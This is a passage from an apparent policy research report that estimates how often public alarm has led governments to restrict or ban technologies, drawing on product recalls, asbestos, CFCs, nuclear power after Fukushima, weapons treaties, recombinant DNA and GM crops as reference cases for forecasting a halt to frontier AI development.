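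A company that learns of a substantial product hazard must immediately report it to the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC). CPSC staff make a preliminary judgment of how serious the hazard is, then negotiate with the company over a refund, repair or replacement. A company can skip the preliminary judgment if it has a plan that it can put into effect within 20 working days, according to CPSC's *Fast Track Questions*. If the company refuses to cooperate, the Commission can order a recall, but generally only after a hearing before an independent officer. The company can then challenge the order in court. Most recalls are voluntary because negotiation is quicker for both sides.

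Calling these recalls "voluntary" is slightly misleading. The company negotiates knowing that an order may follow, and once the CPSC has announced the recall, federal law forbids anyone to sell the affected product. Negotiated recalls are therefore best counted separately from both purely commercial decisions and recalls that a regulator imposed.

CPSC (2026) reported a record 542 recalls and warnings for 2025. The product safety consultant Mays (2026), in *An Analysis of Consumer Product Recalls in 2025*, counted 422 recalls, which leaves about 120 warnings about products whose makers had not agreed to a recall. The agency said the total had risen 32% from the previous year, but CPSC (2025) had reported 369 for 2024, so the increase would be 47%. Mays also found that the number of individual items recalled fell by half while the number of recalls rose, so the trend depends on which a researcher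 counts.

Outright bans are much rarer. Between 1972 and 2018 the CPSC issued about 40 mandatory safety rules and bans under its main law. Most came before 1981, when Congress told the agency to defer to industry standards wherever those would work. Even if all 40 had been bans, each on a different type of product, they would have covered 0.4% of the 10,000 types. The Commission can ban a product only if it finds that no feasible safety standard would protect the public.

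Lawn darts are one of the exceptions. Players threw these heavy, metal-tipped darts at a ring on the grass. In 1970 US regulators banned their sale as toys but let companies sell them to adults with a warning label. Families kept buying them, and over one eight-year period hospitals treated about 6,100 injuries, most of them to children. In April 1987 a dart killed seven-year-old Michelle Snow in California, and her father began to campaign for a ban. The CPSC banned the darts in December 1988, shortly after Congress passed its own law against them.

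The ban came 20 months after Snow's death but 18 years after the first restriction. On the five-level scale it looks like a halt to a whole technology, but it covered only a garden game, and companies could still sell versions with blunt tips.

### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators can ground every aircraft of one model overnight, without a vote by a legislature. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to change their instructions to pilots but let the aircraft keep flying. On 10 March 2019 a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. China grounded the model the next day, the European Union the day after that, and the United States on 13 March, a day after the FAA had said it saw no basis for a grounding.

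In both crashes, flight-control software had repeatedly pushed the nose of the aircraft down. Boeing rewrote the software, the FAA required new pilot training, and the MAX returned to service in the United States after 20 months. The grounding was a level 4 act, the suspension of one product. It did not limit jet travel in general or other versions of the 737, and airlines kept flying older 737s, which did not have that software.

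The case fits the definition of public alarm better than most drug withdrawals, because both crashes were world news. Governments also followed one another. By the time the FAA acted, most other major aviation authorities had grounded the model, which made it harder for the United States to keep it flying.

The FAA had grounded other entire aircraft models, including the DC-10 in 1979 and the Boeing 787 in 2013. But researchers can't calculate how often public alarm led to a grounding, because there is no good list of all the crashes and faults that alarmed the public, many of which led only to inspections or repairs.

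### Why US law banned so few chemicals

When Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1976, about 62,000 chemicals were already in use, and the law let companies keep selling them. A drug company has to show that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it, but the EPA had to show that an existing chemical posed an "unreasonable risk" before restricting it. The agency also had to weigh the costs of acting and choose the "least burdensome" measure that would give enough protection. It often lacked the data to begin, because it could order a company to test a chemical only after finding some reason for concern.

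By 2016 the EPA had used the law's main power to restrict five of 62,000 existing chemicals, or 0.008%. Congress had ordered one of those restrictions, on the industrial fluids known as PCBs. The 0.008% figure is weak evidence of how governments respond to alarm, because most people had never heard of the great majority of these chemicals.

Asbestos was already notorious when the EPA tried to ban it. The mineral fibre causes lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, and workers had been suing its manufacturers for years. In 1989, after a decade of work, the EPA issued a rule that would have phased out almost all asbestos products by 1997. Manufacturers challenged the rule, and in 1991 the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit struck down most of it because the EPA had not shown that a ban was the least burdensome option. The judges found that the agency had compared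 a ban with doing nothing but had not properly examined the measures in between. They also objected to the cost per life saved and remarked that swallowed toothpicks killed more people than some of the banned products would.

The court left in place a ban on new uses and on a few products that companies had already stopped making. For the next quarter-century, the EPA hardly used its power over existing chemicals. US consumption of asbestos still fell by more than 99%, from about 800,000 tonnes in 1973 to a few hundred tonnes a year, mainly because lawsuits made asbestos ruinous to sell and manufacturers found other materials. A forecaster who saw only that decline might wrongly attribute it to a ban.

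Congress removed the "least burdensome" test in 2016. In 2024 alone, the EPA issued rules restricting five chemicals, as many as in the forty years before the reform. One bans the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that US companies still imported. Those uses included filters in chlorine plants, gaskets and some vehicle brakes, and the deadlines for ending them range from months to years. The rule does not require anyone to remove asbestos from existing buildings.

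The rule has survived a change of government and a lawsuit. In 2025 the Trump administration considered rewriting it, which could have taken two and a half years, but dropped the plan that July (Bloomberg Law, *EPA Backs Off Plan to Revamp Chrysotile Asbestos Phase Out Rule*, 2025). Chemical industry associations argued in court that the ban went too far, while a union and public health groups argued that it did not go far enough. On 19 November 2026 the Fifth Circuit dismissed all the challenges because none of the groups had properly shown that it had the right to sue (Judge Engelhardt, *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, 2026). The rule is the first asbestos ban under the 1976 law to survive a challenge in an appeals court, according to the lawyer Gelman (*No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, 2026).

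The judges did not consider whether the ban itself was lawful, so the ruling offers little reassurance about other chemical bans. Two months earlier, a different panel of the same court struck down the 2024 rule on methylene chloride, a solvent, citing errors of law and a lack of substantial evidence (Bergeson, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review and Vacates Methylene Chloride*, 2026). *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) describes an EPA proposal that would let the agency leave some uses and exposures out of its risk evaluations, which would probably give it fewer grounds for bans.

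A dataset would record US asbestos policy differently depending on the year it ends. By 1990 the United States had adopted a near-total ban. In 2000 it had almost no restrictions on the asbestos products still on sale, and in 2026 it bans the last uses of one type of asbestos fibre. More than fifty other countries have banned asbestos altogether.

### CFCs and the Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are the clearest case of governments ending a profitable technology worldwide. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases, then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Nobody had yet observed the damage, but the warning drew wide news coverage and many Americans stopped buying aerosol sprays.

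US agencies used existing powers, including those under the new chemicals law, to ban CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. Sweden, Norway and Canada adopted similar bans. This was a level 3 restriction, and it was relatively cheap because hydrocarbon propellants cost less than CFCs, and pumps and roll-ons needed no propellant. Spray cans had accounted for roughly half of US CFC use. CFCs were harder to replace in refrigeration, foams and solvents, and governments largely left those uses unrestricted.

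By the mid-1980s, growth in these other uses was making up for the fall in aerosol use. In 1980 the EPA had proposed a limit on total production, but it did not pursue the limit after the Reagan administration took office, and DuPont, the largest producer, cut back its search for substitutes. In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was thinning severely every spring. In 1986 DuPont said it could develop substitutes within about five years if regulation created a market for them.

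Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It required industrialised countries to halve their consumption of CFCs by the end of the century, gave developing countries more time, and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. DuPont announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. Later amendments required industrialised countries to phase out CFCs by 1996 and developing countries to do so by 2010, and created a fund to help poorer countries pay for the change. Every member state of the United Nations has since ratified the protocol.

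This success depended on substitutes that, in 1987, looked achievable within a few years, though people sometimes credit substitutes that were already available. Spray cans had substitutes before the ban, but far fewer were available for refrigerators, where companies invested in new chemicals largely because they expected regulation. With substitutes likely to follow, consumers could expect to keep their refrigerators, and DuPont could expect to sell whatever replaced CFCs.

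Counting only the restrictions imposed within ten years of each alarm would classify CFCs as partially banned, because the Montreal Protocol came 13 years after the warning and the halt in industrialised countries came 22 years after the warning.

### Rates per product and rates per alarm

| Group | Number covered | Number removed or restricted | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| New US medicines | 222 | 3 withdrawn (1.4%) | Approved 2001–2010, followed to 2017 |
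| New Canadian medicines | 528 | 22 withdrawn (4.2%) | Approved 1990–2009, followed to 2013 |
| Medicines worldwide | Unknown | 462 withdrawn somewhere, 43 everywhere | 1953–2013 |
| US consumer products: recalls | Unknown | 422 | 2025 |
| US consumer products: mandatory rules and bans | About 10,000 types | About 40 (at most 0.4%) | 1972–2018 |
| Airliner models | No agreed list | 737 MAX suspended | 2019 |
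| Existing US chemicals | About 62,000 | 5 (0.008%) | 1976–2016 |

Where a regulator has workable powers, removing a single product is routine. Hundreds of consumer goods are removed each year, though the chance for any one product is low. Ending a whole technology is rare in every group, and the percentages in the table mostly describe single-product removals.

Many of these acts also had little to do with public alarm. Case reports, typically from doctors who had noticed a reaction in a patient, were the main evidence for 71% of the withdrawals that Onakpoya and colleagues found. CPSC's *2025 Agency Financial Report* (2026) records more than 681,000 reports of harm and more than 67,000 product examinations in one financial year. Of the recalls that Mays analysed, 208 cited a breach of federal rules. Few of these can have alarmed many people, because the products involved had between them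 caused two minor injuries and no deaths.

Public alarm sometimes came after a recall. In 2007 US companies recalled millions of products, many of them toys made in China. The Congressional Research Service's *Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008* describes how public alarm about those recalls led Congress to strengthen the Consumer Product Safety Commission. A dataset that listed the 2007 recalls as responses to alarm would reverse cause and effect.

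To convert a rate per product into a rate per alarm, we need to know how many of the products caused alarm. Suppose 20 of the 222 US drugs did. If all three withdrawn drugs were among those 20, the rate after alarm would be 15%, about ten times the 1.4% rate for all drugs. If only one was, the rate would be 5%. The true rate after alarm is probably above 1.4%, because a drug in the headlines is likely to be more dangerous than average and its regulator is under more pressure.

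Even the corrected rate could be too high for a technology without a comparable regulator. The FDA already had its powers when each of these drugs went on sale, and patients could often take something else. The drug figures are most relevant to whether a regulator with the power to withdraw a single AI model will do so. A halt to training frontier models would be closer to the asbestos and CFC cases, which are too few to yield a percentage.

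## Nuclear power and weapons

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the power supply at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Fuel melted in three reactors, hydrogen explosions wrecked reactor buildings on live television, and more than 150,000 people had to leave the area. Unlike with asbestos or CFCs, more than forty governments had to respond to a single event. Every government with a nuclear programme faced it in the same week, which comes close to a natural experiment.

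Alarm spread far beyond Japan. Bratt (2012), in *The Global Political Aftershocks of the Fukushima-Daiichi Nuclear Accident*, cites a May 2011 poll in which 62% of people across 24 countries opposed nuclear power. Of these countries, only India, Poland and the United States had majorities in favour.

### What 43 governments did after Fukushima

*The World Nuclear Industry Status Report 2010–2011* (Schneider, Froggatt and Thomas, 2011) lists 30 governments, including Taiwan's, with operating reactors on 1 April 2011. Another 13 had none operating but were building or ordering reactors, or had declared that they would. The table covers all 43. A decision to end nuclear power, or to abandon a plan to start it, is level 5. Closing or suspending existing reactors is level 4, and stopping only new ones is level 3.

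| Government | Response by March 2013 | Level | Later policy, to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Closed eight reactors and set closing dates for the other nine | 5 | Closed the last three in 2023 |
| Italy | Voters blocked a return to nuclear power | 5 | Government approved a bill in 2025 to allow it again |
| Belgium | Dropped a planned extension and kept its 2003 phase-out law | 5 | Parliament repealed the phase-out in 2025 |
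| Japan | Kept most reactors idle pending new safety checks | 4 (de facto) | Restarting reactors |
| Taiwan | Decided to close six reactors as each turned 40 | 4 | Closed the last in 2025, then studied a restart |
| Switzerland | Suspended applications for three new reactors | 3 | Banned new reactors from 2018; government proposed lifting the ban in 2025 |
| China | Stopped approving new reactors until late 2012 | 3 | Building more reactors than any other country |
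| Bulgaria | Cancelled a plant because of its cost | Below 3 | Planning new reactors |
| Lithuania | Voters rejected a plant in an advisory referendum | Below 3 | Shelved the plant in 2016 |
| Thailand | Postponed its first reactor | Below 3 | No power reactor |
| France | Safety review | Below 3 | Voted in 2015 to shrink nuclear's share; dropped the target in 2023 |
| South Korea | Safety review | Below 3 | Adopted a phase-out in 2017 and dropped it in 2022 |
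| Spain | Safety review | Below 3 | Agreed in 2019 to close all reactors by 2035 |
| Sweden | Safety review | Below 3 | Lifted its limit on the number of reactors |
| Argentina, Armenia, Brazil, Britain, Canada, Czech Republic, Finland, Hungary, India, Mexico, Netherlands, Pakistan, Romania, Russia, Slovakia, Slovenia, South Africa, Ukraine, United States | Safety reviews, some with compulsory upgrades | Below 3 | Continued with nuclear power |
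| Belarus, Iran, United Arab Emirates | Went ahead | Below 3 | Started their first reactors |
| Egypt, Turkey | Kept their plans | Below 3 | Began building |
| Vietnam | Kept its plans | Below 3 | Cancelled them in 2016 and revived them in 2024 |
| Indonesia, Jordan, Kazakhstan, Poland | Kept their plans | Below 3 | Still planning |

Seven of the 43 governments (16%) adopted a restriction within two years: three at level 5, two at level 4 and two at level 3. The other 36 did less, though most of them also faced a worried public.

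Three of the seven restrictions are debatable. Japan passed no law against running reactors. Utilities shut them down one by one for routine maintenance and then could not restart them, because the government demanded new tests and local leaders withheld their consent. Belgium mostly kept a law it already had. Taiwan's decision was an energy plan for a state-owned utility, and it still allowed for two new reactors. Leaving out these three lowers the rate to 9%. Adding the dropped or delayed plans in Bulgaria, Lithuania and Thailand to the original seven raises it to 23%.

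Bratt counts five countries that phased out nuclear power and thirty that maintained or expanded it, a phase-out rate of 14%. The count includes Japan, where the prime minister promised a gradual phase-out but a later government abandoned it, and omits Taiwan.

The coding also depends on the purpose of the forecast. Someone forecasting whether governments will stop companies from training new AI models, but let them keep running old ones, might code a halt to new reactors as level 5. Switzerland and China would then move up, and the share at level 5 would rise from 7% to 12%.

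These percentages don't measure how often nuclear accidents lead to restrictions, because all 43 governments were responding to the same accident. The 1986 Chernobyl explosion spread far more radiation, yet Schneider and colleagues found that only Italy, Kazakhstan and Lithuania closed all their reactors in the following 25 years. Italy did so after a 1987 referendum, while Lithuania had to close its Chernobyl-type reactors to join the European Union.

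### Why Germany, Italy and Switzerland acted

These countries had no large construction programmes to give up. In May 2010, the World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Power Reactors & Uranium Requirements Archive* (2010) showed no reactors under construction, planned or proposed in Germany. Italy had ten proposals and Switzerland three, but neither had started building. China had 23 reactors under construction and 34 more planned. It stopped approvals for about a year and a half, checked its plants, raised its safety standards and then resumed approvals.

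Germany's nuclear phase-out after the Fukushima disaster largely restored a policy the country had abandoned only months earlier. Around 2000, Chancellor Gerhard Schröder's government negotiated a phase-out with the utilities and made it law (University of Texas at Austin, 2014). His successor, Angela Merkel, opposed the policy and extended the reactors' lives in 2010. She suspended the extension three days after the disaster, according to DW's *Fukushima triggered Germany's nuclear phaseout*. Parliament then set 2022 as the final year, close to the original date.

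In January 2011, two months before the Fukushima accident, Italy's Constitutional Court cleared a referendum that opponents of nuclear power had sought on the government's nuclear plans. About 94% of those who voted in June rejected the plans. Prime Minister Silvio Berlusconi, who was facing scandals at the time, lost three other referendums the same day, so some of the votes against the nuclear plans were probably votes against him.

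The Swiss government suspended applications for new reactors on 14 March 2011 and decided in May not to replace the existing five. Those five could keep running, so the decision cost little at first. The ban on new reactors became law only after 58% of voters approved it in 2017. A count covering only the first two years would not include that law.

The Nuclear Energy Agency, a body of mostly wealthy countries with an interest in nuclear power, reviewed responses to the Fukushima accident over six years. Its *Impacts of the Fukushima Daiichi Accident on Nuclear Development Policies* (2017) concludes that countries committed to nuclear power mostly remained so, while those with phase-out plans accelerated them. In Sweden, voters had backed a phase-out in 1980, but parliament decided in 2010 to allow replacement reactors. The government kept the 2010 policy after Fukushima, although support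 for a phase-out had risen from 15% in 2008 to 36%.

Public opinion explains part of the difference. In the 2011 poll, support for nuclear power averaged 30% in the phase-out countries and 39% in those that carried on. That nine-point gap is based on a handful of phase-out countries, so it is weak evidence for Bratt's claim that opinion is a good predictor. In Japan 41% still supported nuclear power, more than the average in countries that carried on. In France, according to PBS's *Did Fukushima Quash the Global “Nuclear Renaissance”?*, 57% wanted to end the country's reliance on nuclear power, but President Nicolas Sarkozy refused to consider it. France got three-quarters of its electricity from reactors.

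Bernardi, Morales and colleagues (2018), in *The effects of the Fukushima disaster on nuclear energy debates and policies*, compared news reports, polls, legislation and editorials in 12 democracies over two years. They suggest that policy change was more likely when intense protest matched public opinion and had major political allies. Germany met all three conditions. Tens of thousands of people joined a human chain in the first days of the crisis, only 19% of the public supported nuclear power, and two large opposition parties wanted to end its use. Within weeks the Greens had doubled their vote in Baden-Württemberg and were set to lead its government. Bernardi and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis for future research, and the 12 countries it was drawn from cannot also serve as an independent test of it.

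If Germany acted quickly because it had existing plans, its case is a poor guide to how fast a government could halt frontier AI, because no government has an earlier halt on training frontier models that it could restore.

### Reversals since 2011

Most of the seven restrictions have since weakened or ended. China's lasted about 19 months. In 2025 Japan dropped its stated aim of relying on nuclear power as little as possible and planned to get about a fifth of its electricity from reactors in 2040. Belgium repealed its phase-out the same year, and the Swiss and Italian governments moved to undo their bans. High gas prices after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, climate targets and growing demand for electricity all made reactors more attractive.

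Lifting a ban does not by itself bring the industry back. Italy's government wants small modular reactors but has not found investors, according to the anti-nuclear campaign group WISE. Of the six governments that restricted nuclear power and had operating reactors in 2011, only Germany and Taiwan have closed them all. In August 2025, nearly three-quarters of voters in a Taiwanese referendum supported restarting one plant, but turnout was too low for the result to count.

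Two other governments adopted restrictions after the two-year period and later withdrew them. In 2015 France passed a law to cut nuclear power from 75% to 50% of its electricity by 2025, but it later came to see the target as a threat to its energy security, according to Power Technology. South Korea's phase-out lasted from 2017 to 2022. Spain's 2019 agreement to close all its reactors by 2035 also came within ten years of the accident. Including all three countries would raise the ten-year rate to 10 in 43, or 23%, though domestic politics and scandals at Korean plants also contributed to these decisions.

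### Did Three Mile Island stop US construction?

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released little radiation, but the accident frightened the country, and American utilities ordered no new reactors for the rest of the century. Writers therefore often describe this as a de facto moratorium caused by public alarm.

The decline in US reactor building began before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, so the accident cannot have started it. By late 1975, utilities had deferred 122 of 191 reactor projects and cancelled another nine, 69% in total. They placed only a few more orders before 1979 and never finished any of those reactors. Growth in electricity use, which had been about 7% a year, slowed sharply after the 1973 oil crisis, and high interest rates made plants that took a decade to build very expensive. California had already restricted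 new reactors by law in 1976.

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws on case studies by Jeffrey Heninger and puts more weight on regulation. In this account, reactors at first became cheaper as companies built more of them. From about 1970, public opposition and stricter safety rules raised costs. Companies then built fewer plants and tried fewer new designs, so they learned less about building cheaply and safely, and costs stayed high. AI Impacts attributes a tenfold increase in US construction costs to such regulation.

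That figure probably overstates the effect of regulation, since borrowing costs, wages and poor management also made plants more expensive. But the mechanism is plausible, and it matters for coding because a count of bans would miss it. Each new safety rule was only a condition for a licence (level 2), but together the rules could help make a technology too expensive to build. Protest contributed to the rules and delays, though it is hard to estimate how much.

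After the Three Mile Island accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stopped licensing new reactors for about a year. It then required changes to control rooms and operator training, which added to the cost of unfinished plants. Utilities cancelled many more projects, but they also completed dozens, and the number of operating US reactors rose from 69 in 1979 to 112 in 1990. The accident therefore counts as a temporary level 3 restriction at most. Reactor orders had already fallen before it happened, though it may have prevented them from recovering.

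Events after Fukushima also suggest that cost is important. The NRC approved four new reactors in early 2012, about a year after the accident. Georgia utilities finished theirs years late, and South Carolina utilities abandoned theirs in 2017 after costs soared.

### Weapons and the fear of falling behind

A government that closes its reactors can buy electricity or burn gas, but one that gives up a useful weapon may lose a war to a rival that kept it. Many analysts therefore argue that states ban only weapons of little military value. No international police force can make a great power comply, so a state that needs a weapon will refuse to sign a treaty, cheat on it or leave it.

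The argument that states ban weapons of little value can be circular if the only evidence of a weapon's low value is that states banned it. Testing the argument requires evidence from before the ban, such as whether armies were buying or using the weapon. The argument also predicts which states will join a treaty and which will leave when the danger of war grows.

In 1954 a US hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific showered a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive ash, and one of the crew died. In the following years, scientists found strontium-90 from nuclear tests in milk and children's teeth. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union paused testing in 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961 and the United States soon followed. In August 1963, nine years after the accident, the three governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under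 water.

Nuclear tests had great military value, but the treaty is a weaker counterexample than it looks because it allowed tests underground. The United States carried out about two-thirds of its nuclear tests after signing. The superpowers gave up a method for which they had a substitute, much as US companies gave up CFCs in spray cans. Verification also mattered, because each side could detect atmospheric tests from a distance, but they could not agree on how many inspections a ban on underground tests would need. France and China, which were still developing their arsenals, did not sign and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

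The treaty is a level 3 restriction on the five-level scale. It dealt with the fallout that had alarmed the public but left the arms race largely intact.

**Blinding lasers.** In 1995 governments agreed to ban lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. The defence analyst Paul Scharre discusses the ban in a 2018 book excerpted in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*. He observes that an early ban can be easier because a new weapon's usefulness is often unclear, and states may not want to start an arms race for an uncertain gain. The ban is also based on a laser's purpose rather than its power, so armies could keep their rangefinders and targeting lasers.

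This case supports the low-value argument, but it provides little evidence about public alarm. The Red Cross and a small group of governments and campaigners did most of the work to restrict the weapon, which many people had never heard of. The case might not meet the threshold for inclusion in a sample of public alarms.

**Landmines and cluster munitions.** Anti-personnel mines keep killing civilians long after a war ends. Campaigners made them an international cause in the 1990s, and in 1997 governments adopted a treaty that banned their use, production, stockpiling and transfer. A similar treaty on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, followed in 2008. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan have not joined either treaty.

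Russia's war in Ukraine led five of the mine treaty's roughly 165 members to withdraw. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all gave notice in 2025, and their withdrawals had taken effect by February 2026. They made up only 3% of the membership, but they include every NATO country that borders Russia except Norway, which stayed in the treaty. Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending its obligations, although the treaty does not allow a member to withdraw during a war. Lithuania had also left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025, the first country to do so.

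The withdrawals are the best evidence for the low-value argument, because the same governments changed their minds as the threat grew. All five had joined between 2003 and 2012, when a Russian invasion seemed unlikely. When they withdrew, they expected to need mines for the same purpose as before, to slow an attacking army.

### Where the low-value argument falls short

Some states have given up weapons they had found useful. Britain dropped cluster munitions on Iraq in 2003 and joined the ban five years later. Norway's decision to stay in the mine treaty suggests that a government can accept some military disadvantage to uphold a rule it helped create.

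Nuclear weapons are a larger exception. Few weapons have more military value, yet only nine states have them, and only three acquired them after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. President Kennedy worried that as many as 20 states might have the capacity by 1964. However, many of the states without them had an ally's nuclear protection or faced sanctions if they tried to build a bomb, and the treaty let five powers keep theirs. In 1946 US officials proposed a much stricter system, in which a United Nations authority would own the world's uranium mines and reactors. Many politicians and scientists supported the plan, but it failed as the United States and the Soviet Union became rivals.

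Scharre also attributes restraint to fear of retaliation in kind. Germany and Britain both had poison gas in the Second World War but did not use it against each other. Japan used it against China, which could not respond in the same way. On this view, countries can refrain from using even a useful weapon if both sides have it and the rule is simple. "No gas" was a clear rule, while limits on bombing cities broke down. Scharre finds that complete bans have generally held up better than complicated rules about how to use a weapon.

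A more accurate version of the argument is that states accept a ban when they expect to lose little compared with their rivals. They may expect this because the weapon has little use or has a substitute, because an ally protects them, or because their rivals verifiably give it up too. This version is still based on famous cases, so it does not provide a base rate.

### Autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, are a current test of whether public alarm leads to restriction. AI and robotics researchers called for a ban in an open letter in 2015, a year after governments began discussing these weapons at the United Nations in Geneva. The talks take place under the same convention that produced the ban on blinding lasers and work by consensus, so any member can block an agreement. Negotiators were to agree on the elements of a possible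 instrument in time for the convention's review conference in November 2026.

In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, for further consultations on autonomous weapons. Russia voted against. In November 2025 both Russia and the United States voted against a similar resolution in committee. Such votes are not binding, and, as with landmines, the large majority in favor does not include the leading military powers.

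Autonomous weapons are harder to ban than blinding lasers in almost every respect. The war in Ukraine has shown that a drone able to find its own target can keep working after an enemy jams its radio link. Autonomy is hard to distinguish from assistance, and an inspector could not easily tell whether software would let a drone fire without permission. If states accept only bans that barely weaken them against their rivals, the most likely results are general rules on human control that the great powers accept, or a stricter treaty that they don't join. Anyone forecasting a ban on autonomous weapons therefore has to specify which countries the ban must bind.

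## Genetic engineering, cloning and geoengineering

The alarms over genetic engineering, cloning and geoengineering mostly began before anyone had been harmed. Scientists have therefore heard arguments for early action since the 1970s, similar to the argument that governments should act on autonomous weapons before armies depend on them. Several of these alarms led to restrictions. But scientists started some of the best-known pauses themselves, and the US government often withheld research money instead of passing a ban, so a count has to separate scientists' own pauses, withheld funding and bans.

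### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some of them worried that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In July 1974 a US National Academy of Sciences committee led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists worldwide to postpone the experiments that worried it most, which would have given bacteria new antibiotic resistance or toxins, or joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in other cells.

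No law required anyone to observe the pause. It lasted until February 1975, when about 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) recounts how they agreed to resume work under safeguards matched to the estimated danger. Only four or five people voted against the final statement.

The next day, an advisory committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. These first federal rules replaced a voluntary halt with a set of conditions. NIH's fuller guidelines of June 1976 banned a few kinds of experiments and required special laboratories for others, but they did not bind companies that paid for their own research.

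Harvard's plan to build one of these laboratories led to a dispute in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In July 1976 the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on experiments in NIH's more dangerous categories (Science for the People, *Current Opinion*). It then voted unanimously to extend the moratorium by three months (Strike, *Council Extends DNA Experiment Ban*). In January 1977 the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, asked for another 90 days and got 30 (Dalton, *DNA, Eventually*). By then a board of residents had recommended allowing the research. In February the council accepted most of the board's advice and let the work go ahead under local safety rules (Dalton, *City Council Approves DNA Research*).

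Unlike the scientists' pause, the Cambridge moratorium was a binding government act, at level 3 on the five-level scale. But it lasted only seven months, covered one city and did not apply to lower-risk experiments. It also did not drive the industry away. Cambridge Day credits the debate with the city's later biotechnology boom, though that link is hard to prove.

Spivak, Cohen and Adashi (2017), in *Germ-Line Gene Editing and Congressional Reaction in Context*, counted 14 bills in Congress on recombinant DNA between the NIH guidelines and the end of 1978, none of which became law. Some would have set up a study commission, and others would have required licences, with fines of up to $50,000 for violations. Many would therefore have stayed at level 1 or 2 even if they had passed. Two states and six towns and cities adopted their own rules, and one dispute in Congress was whether federal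 law should override them. According to the Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*, Harvard withdrew its support from a House bill after an amendment weakened the override.

The NIH left its rules largely unchanged until the end of 1978, when it began to relax them. Scientists at a 1977 meeting had concluded that the standard laboratory strain of the gut bacterium was very unlikely to become dangerous. In 1978 researchers also used the technique to make human insulin, which Spivak and colleagues suggest may have weakened the demand for regulation. Because the evidence on safety and the prospect of profits arrived at almost the same time, we can't tell from this case which mattered more.

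### Genetically modified crops

Genetically modified (GM) crops reached the European market in 1996. That year, the British government acknowledged that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with mad cow disease. Officials had spent years assuring the public that beef was safe, so people now had less trust in their assurances about GM food, even though mad cow disease had nothing to do with genetic modification. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM food rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 33% to 51% in Britain.

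National governments restricted GM crops before the European Union did. In 1997 Austria and Luxembourg banned a type of GM maize that the EU had approved. These bans count as level 4. Supermarkets began removing GM ingredients in 1998, which was a commercial decision. The EU approved no new GM crops after October 1998, and in June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg, which together had enough votes to block approvals, declared that they would do so until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing.

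No EU law announced the moratorium on approving new genetically modified products. It ended in May 2004, when the European Commission approved a type of modified sweetcorn a few weeks after new labelling rules took effect. While the moratorium was in place, the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the EU had operated a de facto moratorium and caused undue delay.

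The end of the moratorium changed little on European farms. In 2015 the EU allowed its members to ban the cultivation of approved GM crops without having to show that the crops were dangerous, and more than half of them imposed bans in all or part of their territory. In 2018 European farmers grew GM crops on about 0.1 million hectares, compared with more than 70 million in the United States. A dataset that recorded only the moratorium would show a restriction lasting about six years and miss the longer-lasting ones that followed.

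The United States never banned GM crops. In 1986 the government decided that existing agencies would regulate them under existing laws, and in 1992 the FDA announced that it would treat most food from GM plants like other food. One large recall began in 2000, after campaigners found StarLink, a GM maize approved only for animal feed, in taco shells. Food companies recalled hundreds of products, and StarLink's maker gave up its licence. Congress did not pass a national labelling requirement (level 1) until 2016.

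Some of the difference came from who stood to lose from restrictions. Sales of GM seed grew from about $75 million in 1995 to $2.3 billion in 1999, and by then American farmers were planting about half of their soybeans with it. European farmers grew almost none, and shoppers could expect slightly cheaper food at best. Europe's livestock farmers depended on imported soy, much of it genetically modified, but the moratorium let them keep buying the soy the EU had approved in 1996. Governments had spared the most valuable use, much as they had when they banned CFCs in spray cans but not in refrigerators.

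Commercial interests do not explain everything, since Europe had large biotechnology companies of its own and they failed to prevent restrictions. The political scientist David Vogel gives more weight to public pressure and the views of those in power.

The EU has loosened its rules for some newer techniques. In 2018 its highest court ruled that plants made by gene editing, which changes a plant's own DNA at a chosen point, fell under the GM rules. In June 2026 the EU adopted a regulation that splits such plants into two categories, according to the European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026). Plants with a few changes that conventional breeding could also have produced will count as conventional once an authority has verified them. Plants with more extensive changes will still need a risk assessment and an authorisation.

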